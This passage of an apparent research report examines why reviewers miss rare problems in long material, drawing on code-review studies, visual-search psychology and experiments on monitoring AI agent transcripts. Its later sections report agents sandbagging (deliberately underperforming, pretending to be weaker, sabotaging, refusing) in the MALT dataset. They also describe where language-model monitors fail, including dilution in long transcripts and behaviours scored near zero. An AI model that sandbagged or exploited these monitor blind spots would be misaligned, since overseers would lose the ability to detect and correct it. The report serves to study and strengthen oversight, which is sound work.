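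| Lines in the change | Defects found | Found per 1,000 lines | Recall if there are 50 defects per 1,000 lines | Recall if every change has 5 defects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 5 | 50 | 100% | 100% |
| 200 | 5 | 25 | 50% | 100% |
| 400 | 5 | 12.5 | 25% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 5 | 10% | 100% |

The same fall in density could come from a reviewer who misses 90% of the defects in a large change or from one who misses none.

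Even if she does miss 90% of the defects, she misses them because she runs out of time, not because the extra lines make any defect harder to recognise. At 15 defects an hour, she would find all 50 in the 1,000-line change if she spent 200 minutes on it. Splitting the change into ten parts would help only because each part would get its own 20 minutes.

It's unclear whether Cisco's reviewers worked like this. Smart Bear reported that 94% of reviews, whatever their size, found fewer than 20 defects an hour, and concluded that the hourly rate was constant. But most reviews found nothing, which also counts as fewer than 20 an hour, so the figure shows only that high rates were rare.

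The results are also hard to reconcile with each other. Defects found per line equal defects found per hour divided by lines read per hour. If density fell while the hourly rate stayed constant, reviewers must have read large changes faster, yet Smart Bear found no clear relationship between reading speed and size. A different account of the study, *Proof your thousand-line pull requests result in more bugs* (2020), reports that the hourly rate fell above 300 lines and dropped sharply above 500. That would remove the contradiction and be some evidence that reviewers did worse on large changes, though the result would again be the same if large changes contained fewer defects per line.

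Smart Bear interpreted low defect density as a sign of missed defects in large changes, but of clean code in changes that the author had annotated before review. About 15% of reviews had such annotations, and reviewers found very few defects in them. The company considered whether the annotations had made reviewers less critical, but after reading a sample of 300 annotated reviews, it decided that the authors had caught their own mistakes while annotating. Both interpretations may be right, but the density figures can't confirm either.

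### Other figures that people cite for the rule

The online textbook *Modern Code Review* supports the rule with a much larger study of 212,687 pull requests, which it says found that 66% to 75% of all defects are detected in pull requests of 200 to 400 lines. According to its abstract, that study, *From Assessment to Enhancement of Pull Requests at Scale* (Mariotto, Adriano and colleagues, 2025), used language models to score the quality of the pull requests on six software engineering competencies, and tested how professionals rated descriptions that language models had written. The abstract reports no defect counts and nothing about the size of changes.

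Even if the percentage were correct, it wouldn't support the rule. A large share of detected defects could come from changes of 200 to 400 lines because developers submit many changes of that size. Comparing recall between sizes also requires knowing how many defects reviewers missed at each size.

A popular statistic on the other side has the same weakness. Researchers at Microsoft reported in 2015 that only about 15% of review comments point to a possible defect, and concluded that code reviews often don't find bugs. Entropic Thoughts' *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs* objects that this figure doesn't measure what fraction of bugs reviewers find. Reviewers who catch every defect could still write most of their comments about style.

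### Planted defects

Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, planted the defects themselves, so they knew how many there were. They asked 106 people, most of them software developers, to review a change to five short files, without telling them that it contained bugs. One file had a discount rule that left out some eligible customers, and another had a mistake that doubled the shipping cost to the UK. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to see either the discount bug in the first file and the shipping bug in the last, or the reverse.

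| Bug | Found when in the first file | Found when in the last file |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discount | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Shipping | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The discount bug was 25 percentage points less likely to be found in the last file than in the first, which Fregnan and colleagues express as 64% lower odds. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, misquote this as bugs in the first file being 64% more likely to be found, which confuses odds with probability and ignores the shipping bug. The difference for the shipping bug could be due to chance. But the study had so few participants that such a bug could truly be anywhere from about 10 points more likely to be found in the last file to 28 points more likely in the first, so the result doesn't show that position is irrelevant for such bugs.

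Participants may have been less likely to find a bug in the last file partly because they spent less time on it. They had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. However, those who spent longer on the whole review were no more likely to find either bug. About three quarters of the participants said afterwards that the position of the bugs hadn't affected whether they found them, so a team can't rely on reviewers to notice this problem.

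The experiment didn't vary the size of the change, but it shows that careful reviewers can miss bugs even in a change well below the supposed maximum of 400 lines. Each file had 44 to 63 lines, so the whole change had between 220 and 315. The 106 participants each had two bugs to find, and together they found 102 out of a possible 212, or 48%. Fregnan and colleagues had already excluded people who left no comments and spent less than ten minutes on the review.

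Other experiments suggest that size does matter, at least for some defects. According to *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli found in 2019 that reviewers performed significantly better on small changes than on longer ones. The longer changes were also more complex, so length alone may not explain the difference. Baum and colleagues also linked working memory to finding defects that involve several distant parts of the code, but only weakly to finding other defects. As a change grows, a reviewer who must remember an earlier file to see what is wrong with a later one has more to keep in mind.

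### Attention and later defects in real projects

Records of real projects cover far more reviews than experiments do, but they contain no planted defects, so researchers have to measure attention and missed defects indirectly. Fregnan and colleagues also analysed 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects and found that files that came later in a pull request received fewer comments, even after they allowed for the number of changed lines, the number of commenters and whether the file was a test.

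Rahman and colleagues studied 330,343 pull requests that changed at least two files. Each additional file reduced the odds that any given file received a comment by about 8.7%. For example, if 20% of the files in two-file changes received a comment, about 5% would in 20-file changes. The number of files to review would rise tenfold, but the average number with comments would rise only from 0.4 to 0.9. Some of the decline in the share of files with comments may be harmless, since large changes can include many routine files that don't need one.

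Their measure of missed defects is less convincing. They counted a file as having a hidden bug if the next pull request to change it did so in a commit whose description contained a word such as "bug", "fix" or "fail". By this standard, 57% of the files had one, which suggests that the measure also picks up a lot of ordinary follow-up work. The rate rose only from 56.7% for files in first position to 61.5% for those in 30th. Only large changes have a 30th file, so even this small difference may be due to the size of the change rather than the file's position.

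The rate was also lowest for medium-sized changes. It was 35.1% for changes with ten files, compared with more than 60% for two or three files and more than 59% for over 20. Rahman and colleagues suggest that very small changes may give reviewers too little context. Another possibility is that developers often make small changes to code they are still repairing, so another fix is likely to follow however well someone reviewed the first.

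In *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014) counted the defects that developers fixed in the six months after a release. They compared the components of large open-source projects, allowing for factors such as size, earlier defects and the number of occasional contributors. In Qt 5.0.0, a release of a toolkit for building applications, every change had a recorded review in 87% of the components with later defects and in 90% of all components, so a complete review record was a poor indicator of quality.

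Reviewers' behavior in those reviews was more informative. McIntosh and colleagues looked only at components with complete records, in two releases of Qt and one of the image analysis toolkit ITK. In all three releases, components had more defects when more of their changes had been approved without discussion. Approval faster than 200 lines an hour predicted defects in one release, and approval only by a change's own author did so in another. In the most extreme case, the model estimated five additional defects in components where authors had approved at least 84% of the changes themselves.

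Of these measures, speed is the most closely related to size, since a change of 1,000 lines counts as rushed if approval comes within five hours. The link between superficial reviews and defects is a correlation, and a component that nobody cares about may have more of both. Large changes tend to get less attention per file, but neither study followed the same changes from size through review to defects.

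### Reviewing code that AI agents write

Coding agents can produce large changes faster than people can read them. *Modern Code Review* warns of "rubber stamping", where a reviewer sees that a huge change has passed the automated tests and approves it without reading it. The textbook also cites an analysis of 567 pull requests that Claude Code wrote for open-source projects. Maintainers accepted 83.8% of them, and nearly 55% were merged without further changes. These figures could reflect good code, superficial review or both.

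Ash's self-published *What I learned analyzing 800K GitHub pull requests* suggests that many large code changes get no review. It covers 802,979 merged pull requests, which are proposed changes that became part of the program. Of those with more than 1,000 lines, 90% had no approval, request for changes or review comment, up from 83% in 2024. The data include projects with a single developer, who has nobody else to review the changes. The increase coincided with the spread of coding agents, but that doesn't show that agents caused it.

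People who comment on an agent's work sometimes have to look beyond the change itself. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, analysed 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests and found that 6.5% named existing code outside the change. The true share is probably higher, because the method misses many such references. The odds of a comment naming outside code were 35% higher for every tenfold increase in the number of code files in the project, and pull requests by humans showed a similar pattern. Limiting the size of a change therefore doesn't fully limit what a reviewer has to read, since a short change to a large program may depend on code in many other files.

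Companies also use AI to review code. Microsoft's *Enhancing Code Quality at Scale with AI-Powered Code Reviews* (July 2025) reported that the company's AI reviewer covered more than 90% of its pull requests, or over 600,000 a month. Such a tool doesn't get tired, but language models can overlook harmful actions in long transcripts, so it may have some of the same trouble with large changes as people do. *DeputyDev* (2025), a company's study of its own review assistant, found that the tool was most useful on small pull requests and less useful on large ones. But the study measured the time reviewers saved, not the defects that they or the tool missed.

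None of these studies measured how many defects reviewers miss in large AI-written changes. Researchers could adapt the experiment by Fregnan and colleagues by planting the same bug in agents' pull requests and varying the amount of correct code around it. They would need to record how long each person spent reviewing, to distinguish bugs missed for lack of time from bugs missed through loss of attention.

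### Smaller changes

The usual advice is to submit smaller changes. According to *Modern Code Review*, the median change at Google is 24 lines long. Splitting up a large change seems especially sensible when it mixes unrelated tasks. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that irrelevant work in a pull request makes reviewers more likely to miss critical changes, which is what this report calls dilution.

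But there is little evidence that splitting a change helps reviewers find more defects. In a controlled experiment by di Biase et al. (2018), developers reviewed either a mixed change or the same work in separate parts. Those who reviewed the separate parts raised fewer false alarms but didn't find more defects.

Splitting a large change probably doesn't save time either. *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?* (2022) found that smaller pull requests took no less time to be accepted or merged than larger ones. Much of that time may be spent waiting, so it doesn't measure how long people spend reading. Still, a team that splits one large change into ten small ones should plan for more reviewing time. In the example of the reviewer with 20 minutes per change, splitting helped only because it added reviewing time.

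Splitting a change can also hide harm that comes from how the parts work together, because a reviewer may approve each part without seeing the problem. Some teams submit a series of small changes that build on each other, so that reviewers can read one at a time and still see their order. Someone should still check the combined result.

### A different order

Another remedy is to change the order of the files, which most review tools list alphabetically. Only 10.2% of the 1,355 developers in an earlier survey by Rahman and colleagues considered alphabetical order the best. *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025) looked for signs that reviewers follow other orders, such as starting with the file with the largest change. Fregnan and colleagues suggest showing the most problematic files first.

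The benefit of reordering files is uncertain. *Modern Code Review* mentions an experiment by Baum and colleagues that couldn't establish that order affects how efficiently people review. Some file also always has to come last, and in Fregnan and colleagues' experiment, moving the discount bug to the front moved the shipping bug to the back.

If two people review a change, they could read the files in opposite orders. Based on the results for the discount bug, the chance that at least one of two independent reviewers finds the bug is 59% if both see it last and 75% if one sees it first. The real gain may be smaller, because people tend to miss the same difficult bugs. Many changes have only one reviewer, including more than three quarters of those at Google. For these changes, a random order would at least prevent the same files from always coming last, and authors couldn't choose a file's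 position by choosing its name.

### Directing effort by risk

Teams can also give more time to the changes that could do the most damage. Entropic Thoughts proposes an extreme version, in which teams that produce more than about 300 lines per developer per day review only the most important 300. This makes good use of limited time if the team can tell which lines matter.

A ranking of files can easily repeat reviewers' existing habits. Some research on file order treats the files that attracted the most attention in past reviews as the most problematic, so a file that reviewers have always skipped would rank low even if it had contained serious defects. Test files are a likely example, since in Fregnan and colleagues' data their odds of receiving any comment were about half those of other files, after allowing for size and position.

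In 2024, the engineer Andres Freund discovered a backdoor in xz, a compression tool found on most Linux systems, after noticing that logins were unusually slow. The attacker had become a trusted maintainer of the project and had hidden part of the backdoor among routine test files. A ranking of files by apparent risk might well have put these near the bottom.

A team that ranks changes by risk should therefore also read a random sample of the low-ranked ones in full. If it reads 5% of them, a single harmful change among them has a 5% chance of being in the sample. If an agent makes one such change a week, the chance that at least one is sampled within a year is 93%. Random checks are thus much better at exposing a repeated problem than at stopping a single planned attack, and the reviewer still has to recognise the harm.

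## People searching for rare targets

A reviewer who reads a random sample of low-risk changes will find nothing wrong with most of them, and people who rarely find anything miss a larger share of what is there. Psychologists have studied this problem mainly by asking people to search images for a target, such as a knife in an X-ray of luggage or a tumour in a medical scan.

### Time, rarity and the number of items

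Three different effects can cause lapses in a long, dull search, although people tend to blame any lapse on fatigue. Attention can decline with time on task. People can miss more targets because few cases contain one, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. They can also search more slowly or less thoroughly because a single case contains more items.

Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, measured attention over time and the prevalence effect in 141 students. To test attention, they showed letters one at a time for about 15 minutes and asked the students to press a button whenever an X followed an A. On average, the students did about as well in the last quarter of the test as in the first. The students also searched for a letter T in displays of 24 similar shapes. They were scored on the share of targets they found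 minus the share of displays without a T that they wrongly flagged. The score was 56% when half the displays contained a T and 40% when a tenth did. The search with rare targets took longer, so declining attention may have contributed to the gap, but it's unlikely to explain all of it.

Dilution always increases the number of items in a case, but it doesn't necessarily trigger the prevalence effect. When reviewers judge whole transcripts, adding harmless commands to a harmful transcript doesn't change the share of transcripts that are harmful. But if a reviewer approves or rejects each command separately, prevalence falls from 5% with one harmful command among 20 to 0.1% with one among 1,000. A long transcript also takes longer to read, so the reviewer's attention has more time to decline.

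How much attention declines depends on the task. In the classic experiments on vigilance (the ability to stay attentive for long periods), signals lasted only a moment, so a person whose mind wandered had no second chance to see them. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, notes that a screening image stays visible until the expert moves on. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, cite evidence that attention may not decline when professionals read mammograms in a clinic, where the task is motivating. Watching an agent's actions scroll past is more like the classic experiments than reading a finished transcript is.

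Attention can also lapse briefly at any point. *Error-prone states in visual search* reanalysed several datasets and found that errors often came soon after other errors, especially in tasks without feedback.

### Misses by volunteers and experts

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers search simulated X-ray images of luggage for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to Kunar and colleagues. At a prevalence of 1%, a person has to look at 2,000 images to see 20 targets, which is one reason researchers rarely run such experiments with experts.

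For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists at a hospital over nine months. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the mammograms there showed cancer. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 test cases in a single session, so half the cases they saw showed cancer.

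The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic but 12% in the session. They wrongly flagged 20% of the healthy cases in the clinic and 27% in the session, a difference that could be due to chance. In the session, all six radiologists found seven of the 15 cancers that their practice had missed in the clinic. Tiredness is unlikely to explain the higher miss rate in the clinic, since the radiologists missed fewer cancers in the session even though they read 100 cases in about three hours.

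However, the two settings differed in more than prevalence. The radiologists knew the session was an experiment, where a false alarm wouldn't send a healthy woman for more tests, and this may have made them more willing to report a cancer. Evans and colleagues argue that the radiologists should, if anything, have been more motivated in the clinic.

Wolfe reports similar prevalence effects in newly trained airport screeners and in specialists who read cervical cancer tests. Peltier and Becker cite a miss rate as high as 95% for baggage screeners, but without a comparison at higher prevalence, it is unclear how many of the misses were due to rarity.

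A rare type of target can be hard to find even if targets in general are common. Mitroff and Biggs analyzed millions of searches from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players inspect simulated luggage, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*. Players found only 27% of the items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, but 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Mitroff told Medical Xpress (2013) that half of all searches contained a target, so a long run of bags without targets can't explain the difference.

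Players may also have found the rarest items harder to recognise because they had seldom seen them. In either case, a reviewer who often flags careless code could still miss a rare act of sabotage.

### A stricter threshold

The main explanation for the prevalence effect is that people want more evidence before reporting a target when targets are rare. Suppose each case gives a reviewer some level of suspicion. These levels follow a bell curve centred on 0 for harmless cases and on 2 for harmful ones, both with a standard deviation of 1. A reviewer with a neutral threshold of 1, halfway between the centres, flags 84% of the harmful cases and 16% of the harmless ones.

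If the reviewer raises the threshold by one standard deviation, recall falls to 50% and the false-positive rate to 2.3%. The curves are still two standard deviations apart, so the reviewer can tell harmful from harmless cases as well as before. On the same assumptions, raising the threshold by about 0.95 standard deviations would increase misses from 7% to 30%, as in the luggage experiment.

The table applies this example to 10,000 cases, of which 100 are harmful. The last row shows the threshold with the fewest total errors.

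| Threshold | Harmful cases found | Harmless cases flagged | Total errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (neutral) | 84 | 1,571 | 1,587 |
| 2 | 50 | 225 | 275 |
| 3.3 | 10 | 5 | 95 |

A reviewer who only wants to be right as often as possible should therefore miss 90% of the harmful cases, which results in barely fewer errors than the 100 made by flagging nothing. The neutral threshold is the best choice only if a miss is as bad as 99 false alarms. Raising the threshold for rare events is usually sensible in everyday life, as Evans and colleagues note, but it's a poor habit in a job where misses are much worse than false alarms.

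*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a prevalence of about half with a lower one, usually 2% to 5%. People's thresholds were an average of 1.8 standard deviations stricter when targets were rare. This unit reflects how much results vary between people, so it isn't comparable with the distances in the example above. People's ability to tell targets from non-targets differed by only 0.13 standard deviations, which could be due to chance.

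The true shift in thresholds may be smaller. Small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, which can be a sign that researchers published only the striking results. Caruso and colleagues also had usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons.

The shift was almost one standard deviation larger in experiments that gave feedback after every case. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms there was nothing to find, which teaches people to expect nothing. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) found that rarity increased misses when people received feedback. Without feedback, misses didn't reliably change, but false alarms rose. Reviewers of code or transcripts seldom learn right away whether they were correct, so experiments with constant feedback may overstate the effect on them. But radiologists get only partial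 feedback, and they still missed more cancers in the clinic.

It's unclear whether a stricter threshold fully explains the radiologists' results. Under the bell-curve assumption, cancers and healthy cases were 1.8 standard deviations apart in the session but 1.4 in the clinic. If the separation had stayed at 1.8, a threshold strict enough to lower false alarms to 20% would have raised misses to only about 17%, not the clinic's 30%. But the clinic's false-alarm rate comes from just 50 healthy cases, and the true rate could be as low as 11%. At that rate, a stricter threshold alone would raise misses to about 28%.

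### Stopping the search too soon

The threshold for calling an item a target only matters for the items a person has looked at. In Wolfe and Van Wert's 2010 model, searchers also have a quitting threshold, which determines how long they look before deciding there is nothing to find. When targets are rare, people give up sooner.

Quitting early can be mistaken for a stricter threshold because both lead a person to find fewer targets and raise fewer false alarms, but quitting early avoids fewer false alarms for the same loss of recall. Suppose the reviewer with the neutral threshold inspects only 60% of each case. Recall falls from 84% to about 50%, as it did with the stricter threshold, but false alarms fall from 16% to only about 10%, not to 2.3%. Telling this reviewer to be more suspicious would not help them find harm in the 40% they don't inspect.

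In Peltier and Becker's study, students who searched longer before calling a display empty did better at finding rare targets. The correlation was 0.79, compared with 0.29 for how well a student sustained attention in the letter test. However, making people take longer doesn't necessarily help, because they can spend the extra time without looking at anything new. In several experiments, people who were forced to wait before answering missed about as many rare targets in difficult searches as before.

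Eye tracking shows which misses come from incomplete searches. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) recorded where students looked while they searched displays of 24 letters for a T or an O. Students looked directly at about 16 of the 24 letters before correctly reporting that a display had no target. They missed 32% of the targets, and in more than half of those misses they had never looked directly at the target. In the rest, they had looked at it but not reported it.

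Extra items don't always increase misses if people take the time to search them. In another of Becker and colleagues' experiments, students found 69% of the targets in displays of 12 letters and took about 2.7 seconds to call a display empty. A different group searched displays of 24 letters and found 68%, but took 7 seconds. The comparison is rough because the participants differed and only the second group had their eyes tracked. Still, the results suggest that dilution does more harm when the time for each case is fixed.

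*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019) reports that airport screeners often take only about six seconds per image. In the paper's own experiments, people found far fewer targets, and took longer, when objects in an image overlapped more. They more often failed to look at the target, and more often failed to recognise it when they did. If a bag is too cluttered to judge, screeners can send it for a hand search even though they haven't seen anything suspicious. Code reviewers could likewise refuse to approve a change that is too large to check, but they rarely do.

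People may also lose track of what they have searched. Wolfe describes radiologists who looked for signs of lung cancer in scans made up of many image slices. They seemed to miss more targets by never looking at them than radiologists do with single images, perhaps because they overestimated how much of the scan they had covered. The researchers had put a picture of a gorilla into five of the slices, and only 4 of the 24 radiologists reported it.

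Finding one problem can make people miss another, an effect known as satisfaction of search. Wolfe notes that the name is misleading, because people often keep searching after finding the first target. A reviewer who finds a trivial bug may therefore be less likely to notice a serious one in the same code change, even after reading all of it.

### Bursts of targets and inserted test items

If rarity changes how people search, making targets more common should help. Wolfe and colleagues tried this in 2007 with luggage images. According to Chen and Howe's *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016), people searched 1,000 images, 2% of which contained a target, without feedback. The researchers interspersed ten bursts of 40 images, half of which contained a target, and gave feedback on each image in the bursts. The miss rate for the rare targets fell to the rate in the bursts. However, false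 alarms rose, and people were no better at telling targets from harmless objects.

Later studies of airport screeners and cervical cancer specialists found that bursts did improve discrimination. But the effect fades within a few dozen cases, so people need frequent bursts, which added 40% to the work in the 2007 experiment.

Becker and colleagues instead scattered single test items among the real ones and told people after each whether they had found the target. (They call these items "probe trials", which are unrelated to the probes that read a model's activations.) In their final experiment, recall on the real items rose from 68.7% to 74.4%. False alarms stayed below 1.8% and didn't measurably increase, so people weren't simply becoming more willing to report a target. People who received no feedback on the test items improved about as much, which suggests that the gain came mainly from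 seeing more targets.

The gain depended on what the test items contained. In an earlier experiment, students searched for both Ts and Os, but some students' test items all contained the same letter. Those students got better at finding only that letter. Eye tracking helps explain why, as it showed that with test items, students looked at about as many letters as before but looked first at those that resembled the more common test target. The share of targets they missed without looking at them fell from 17.8% to 12.5%.

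The method also requires many test items. In the final experiment, 40% of the displays contained a target after the researchers added test items. If 1% of a team's real cases were harmful, the team would have to add 6,500 harmful test cases to 10,000 real ones to reach that level. If recall rose by the same 5.7 percentage points, the team would find about six more of its 100 real harmful cases. The gain could be larger where targets are initially rarer, but Becker and colleagues didn't test this.

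Airports already use a system called Threat Image Projection, which adds fictitious weapons to X-ray images of real bags and tells screeners when they have found one. Becker and colleagues cite research showing that detection improved at airports that adopted it and that screeners found their work more engaging. The performance data are classified, so outsiders can't easily check how much the system helps or how many false alarms it adds.

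### Feedback, rewards and instructions

Another approach is to make people more worried about misses. Kunar and colleagues had untrained volunteers look for cancers in mammograms, 4% of which contained one. They told some volunteers that they were missing about 40% of cancers while most people miss 20%, regardless of how the volunteers had actually done. These volunteers missed fewer cancers than those who received no feedback, but they also raised more false alarms and were no better at telling mammograms with cancer from those without.

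In a second experiment, Kunar and colleagues gave volunteers false feedback about both misses and false alarms, hoping to reduce both. Misses didn't fall, and false alarms rose. A team would have trouble using this method anyway, because reviewers who discovered the deception would have little reason to trust later feedback.

Offering rewards avoids the deception. Kunar and colleagues describe an experiment in which paying people for correct answers and penalising misses reduced the prevalence effect. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* also found that rewards reduced the effect when people searched for several types of target. Paying more for a detected target makes a miss more costly relative to a false alarm, so the threshold model predicts that people will also flag more harmless cases. Tests of rewards therefore need to count false alarms as well as misses.

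A smaller gap in detection rates between rare and common targets isn't always an improvement. Paavola and Moore, in *The effect of prevalence in a continuous monitoring task*, had people watch moving scenes and gave some of them an additional task. The additional task narrowed the gap, but only because people missed more of the common targets.

Becker and colleagues list other failed attempts to reduce these misses. People missed just as many rare targets when an eye tracker showed them which parts of the display they hadn't looked at, or when they saw half the items first and the rest later. Asking people to pick the item that looked most like a target eliminated the prevalence effect, and they often picked the actual target. But this method flags an item in every case, including the harmless ones. When researchers then asked whether the chosen item really was a target, the prevalence effect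 returned.

### A second reader

Double reading, in which two people judge the same case, is standard in some breast screening programmes. Suppose each reader misses 30% of harmful cases and wrongly flags 20% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. Following up every case that either reader flags would reduce misses to 9% but raise false alarms to 36%. Following up only the cases that both flag would reduce false alarms to 4% but raise misses to 51%.

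Results on double reading are mixed. Chen and Howe cite the 2007 luggage research, in which when one person missed a target, the other often did too. Kunar and colleagues, however, cite evidence that double reading reduces the prevalence effect.

The visibility of the target may explain part of the disagreement. *Errors in visual search* found that people missed clearly visible targets almost at random, so a second look has a good chance of finding them, but missed faint targets more consistently. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* showed people the same displays twice. When a display contained one faint and one clear target, they missed the same target both times in 12.8% of displays, compared with an expected 6.8% if misses were random. The same person did both searches, and a second person may miss different targets. Still, double reading probably helps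 most when a reader has overlooked harm that is easy to recognise, which is the kind of miss dilution produces.

Chen and Howe compared double reading with inserted test cases at roughly the same workload. Their volunteers, mostly students, searched simulated images, 4% of which contained a target. Under double reading, two people judged each image and a third settled disagreements. With inserted test cases, only one person initially judged each real image. The researchers used the time saved to add test images, which raised the share of images with a target to 44%. Other volunteers then reviewed the real images that the first person had flagged.

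With targets that looked like tumours, the test cases probably raised recall, but the false alarm rate nearly tripled to about 20%. The volunteers discriminated no better than under double reading, and Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. With letters, which were easier to tell from the background, there was weak evidence that the test cases improved discrimination. Becker and colleagues also used letters, and their test cases added almost no false alarms. Test cases may therefore work best when people can easily recognise a target once they look at it, and may mainly make people readier to report a target when they can't.

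### From images to transcripts

The threshold model should also apply to text, because it covers any decision about whether to flag something. Caruso and colleagues describe similar shifts when people look for road hazards or compare faces, at least when they receive feedback. *Normal blindness* (Wolfe, Kosovicheva and Wolfe, 2022) gives the same explanation for why people miss typos in a paper and cyclists at a junction. Human reviewers may therefore raise their threshold after reading many harmless transcripts, whereas a language model that judges each transcript in a fresh session has no memory of the earlier ones.

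Incomplete inspection is probably a bigger problem with text than with images. A screener can dismiss a nearly empty tray at a glance, but a reader has to go through a transcript to understand it. A transcript of 500,000 tokens has about 375,000 words, which would take 25 hours to read at 250 words a minute. A reviewer with one hour can read 4% of it, and changing the threshold for flagging content doesn't help with the rest unless something directs the reviewer to the right passage. Code reviewers comment less on later files even in changes much smaller than this transcript.

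The image experiments also provide little evidence about harm that depends on several passages, such as a command that is harmful only given the user's instructions. A reader can look directly at such a command, understand it and still miss the harm.

To measure these effects directly, a company could slip known harmful cases into the normal work of its content moderators or the people who oversee its AI agents, as Evans and colleagues did with radiologists. Varying the share of harmful cases separately from their length would distinguish the prevalence effect from dilution. A record of which passages each person opened would show whether those who missed the harm had opened the passage containing it. The experiment would need a few hundred harmful cases for a precise result. With 50 cases and a measured miss rate of 30%, the true rate could be anywhere from 19% to 44%. The cases should also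 cover many kinds of harm. If they all involved stolen data, reviewers might learn to look for stolen data and get no better at noticing a disabled test.

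## Reading long transcripts in pieces

A reviewer with one hour can read only a small part of a long transcript, but a program can read all of it. In chunked monitoring, a monitor scores the transcript in pieces, or chunks, and then combines the scores. Harmless text then dilutes a harmful passage only within its own chunk, however long the transcript is. But unlike in the repeated checks that Martin and Roger tried, the monitor scores an action without seeing most of the text before it, which may include the user's instructions.

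### Sandbagging in chunks of 20 messages

MALT is a dataset of long agent transcripts from the evaluation group METR, with labels for the kind of misbehaviour each one contains. Participants in a 30-hour research sprint used 553 of these transcripts, none longer than 150,000 tokens, to compare chunked monitoring with reading the whole transcript. The agent behaved normally in 293 of them and sandbagged (underperformed on purpose) in the rest.

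The monitor was GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, which scored transcripts for deception from 0 to 100. It scored each transcript once as a whole and once in chunks of 20 messages, where a message could be an instruction, a reply or the result of a tool call. The chunked version used the highest chunk score. Both versions had a flagging threshold of 50.

| What the agent did | Share of whole-transcript misses that chunking caught |
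| --- | --- |
| Solved only part of the task | about 93% |
| Pretended to be a weaker model | about 86% |
| Refused | about 45% |
| Sabotaged the task | slight gain |
| Reasoned about things the task didn't require | none (both methods missed all 53) |
| Gave up although it could have continued | none (both methods missed all 17) |

Reading the whole transcript caught only one case that chunking missed. Chunking gives a monitor more chances to flag something, since a transcript of 200 messages gets ten scores instead of one. That also means more chances to flag a harmless transcript by mistake, but the chunked monitor flagged none of the 293 harmless transcripts. Its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 1%.

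It's less clear that length caused the misses. Nobody tested this by adding harmless text to a fixed transcript, and chunking helped with short transcripts as well as long ones. Both methods found refusals more easily in longer transcripts, perhaps because these contained more refusals. Chunking may have helped most where the revealing messages were close together, but the experimenters didn't measure this.

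The sandbagging was also mostly artificial, because METR's researchers had instructed the agents to do it in every category except giving up. In the category with the largest gain, they had told the agent to leave part of the task unsolved so that the user could learn from it. The experimenters removed these instructions before monitoring, so behaviour that a user might have wanted looked like sandbagging. Neither method was given the instructions, so the comparison is fair. In ordinary use, the whole transcript would contain such an instruction but most chunks wouldn't, so chunking could produce false alarms that this experiment couldn't reveal.

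Both methods gave scores near 0 to all 70 transcripts in the last two categories. A monitor that doesn't recognise a behaviour won't find it in a smaller chunk, and with scores that low, a different threshold would catch few of these transcripts. The experiment is good evidence that chunking can help, but it used one model, one chunk size and one threshold, so the percentages may not hold in other setups.

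### How many actions to review at once

Nobody knows whether 20 messages was a good choice. The most careful measurement of the effect of review length comes from a related setting, in which a monitor approves an agent's planned actions before the agent carries them out. In *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, Han, Yan and Zhang (2026) paired correct plans with copies in which they replaced one action with a faulty one that the software would still accept, such as cancelling a different customer's order.

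The monitor saw the final action alone or the last two, three, five or eight actions, and had to approve or reject them. Any fault was always in the final action, so the number of actions shown could change while the fault stayed the same. The table shows results for two of the six models on customer service plans from an online shop. It gives the percentage of faulty plans that the monitor rejected, followed by the percentage of correct plans it rejected.

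| Actions per review | Llama-3.3-70B | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 76.5 / 41.9 | 98.5 / 3.2 |
| 2 | 79.5 / 19.4 | 100 / 19.4 |
| 3 | 89.5 / 54.8 | 100 / 32.3 |
| 5 | 91.5 / 80.6 | 100 / 74.2 |
| 8 | 97.0 / 93.5 | 100 / 100 |

Han and colleagues scored each monitor by subtracting the share of correct plans it rejected from the share of faulty plans it rejected, because a monitor that rejects everything also catches every fault. Guessing scores 0 and perfect separation scores 1. Longer reviews would have looked better if the score had counted only the faulty plans rejected. Llama's score peaked at 0.602 with two actions and fell to 0.035 with eight. All six models did best with one or two actions, both in the shop and in a second setting where agents used several apps. The shop results rest on only 31 correct plans, so small differences between neighbouring rows mean little.

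A single action sometimes gave Llama too little context. It often flagged details that were unclear on their own, and including the previous action resolved many of these flags. Reviewing actions in pairs also used fewer tokens per action. Each call used about 655 tokens for instructions and background, plus 135 for each action. The total per action was therefore about 790 tokens for actions reviewed alone, 463 for pairs and 217 for groups of eight.

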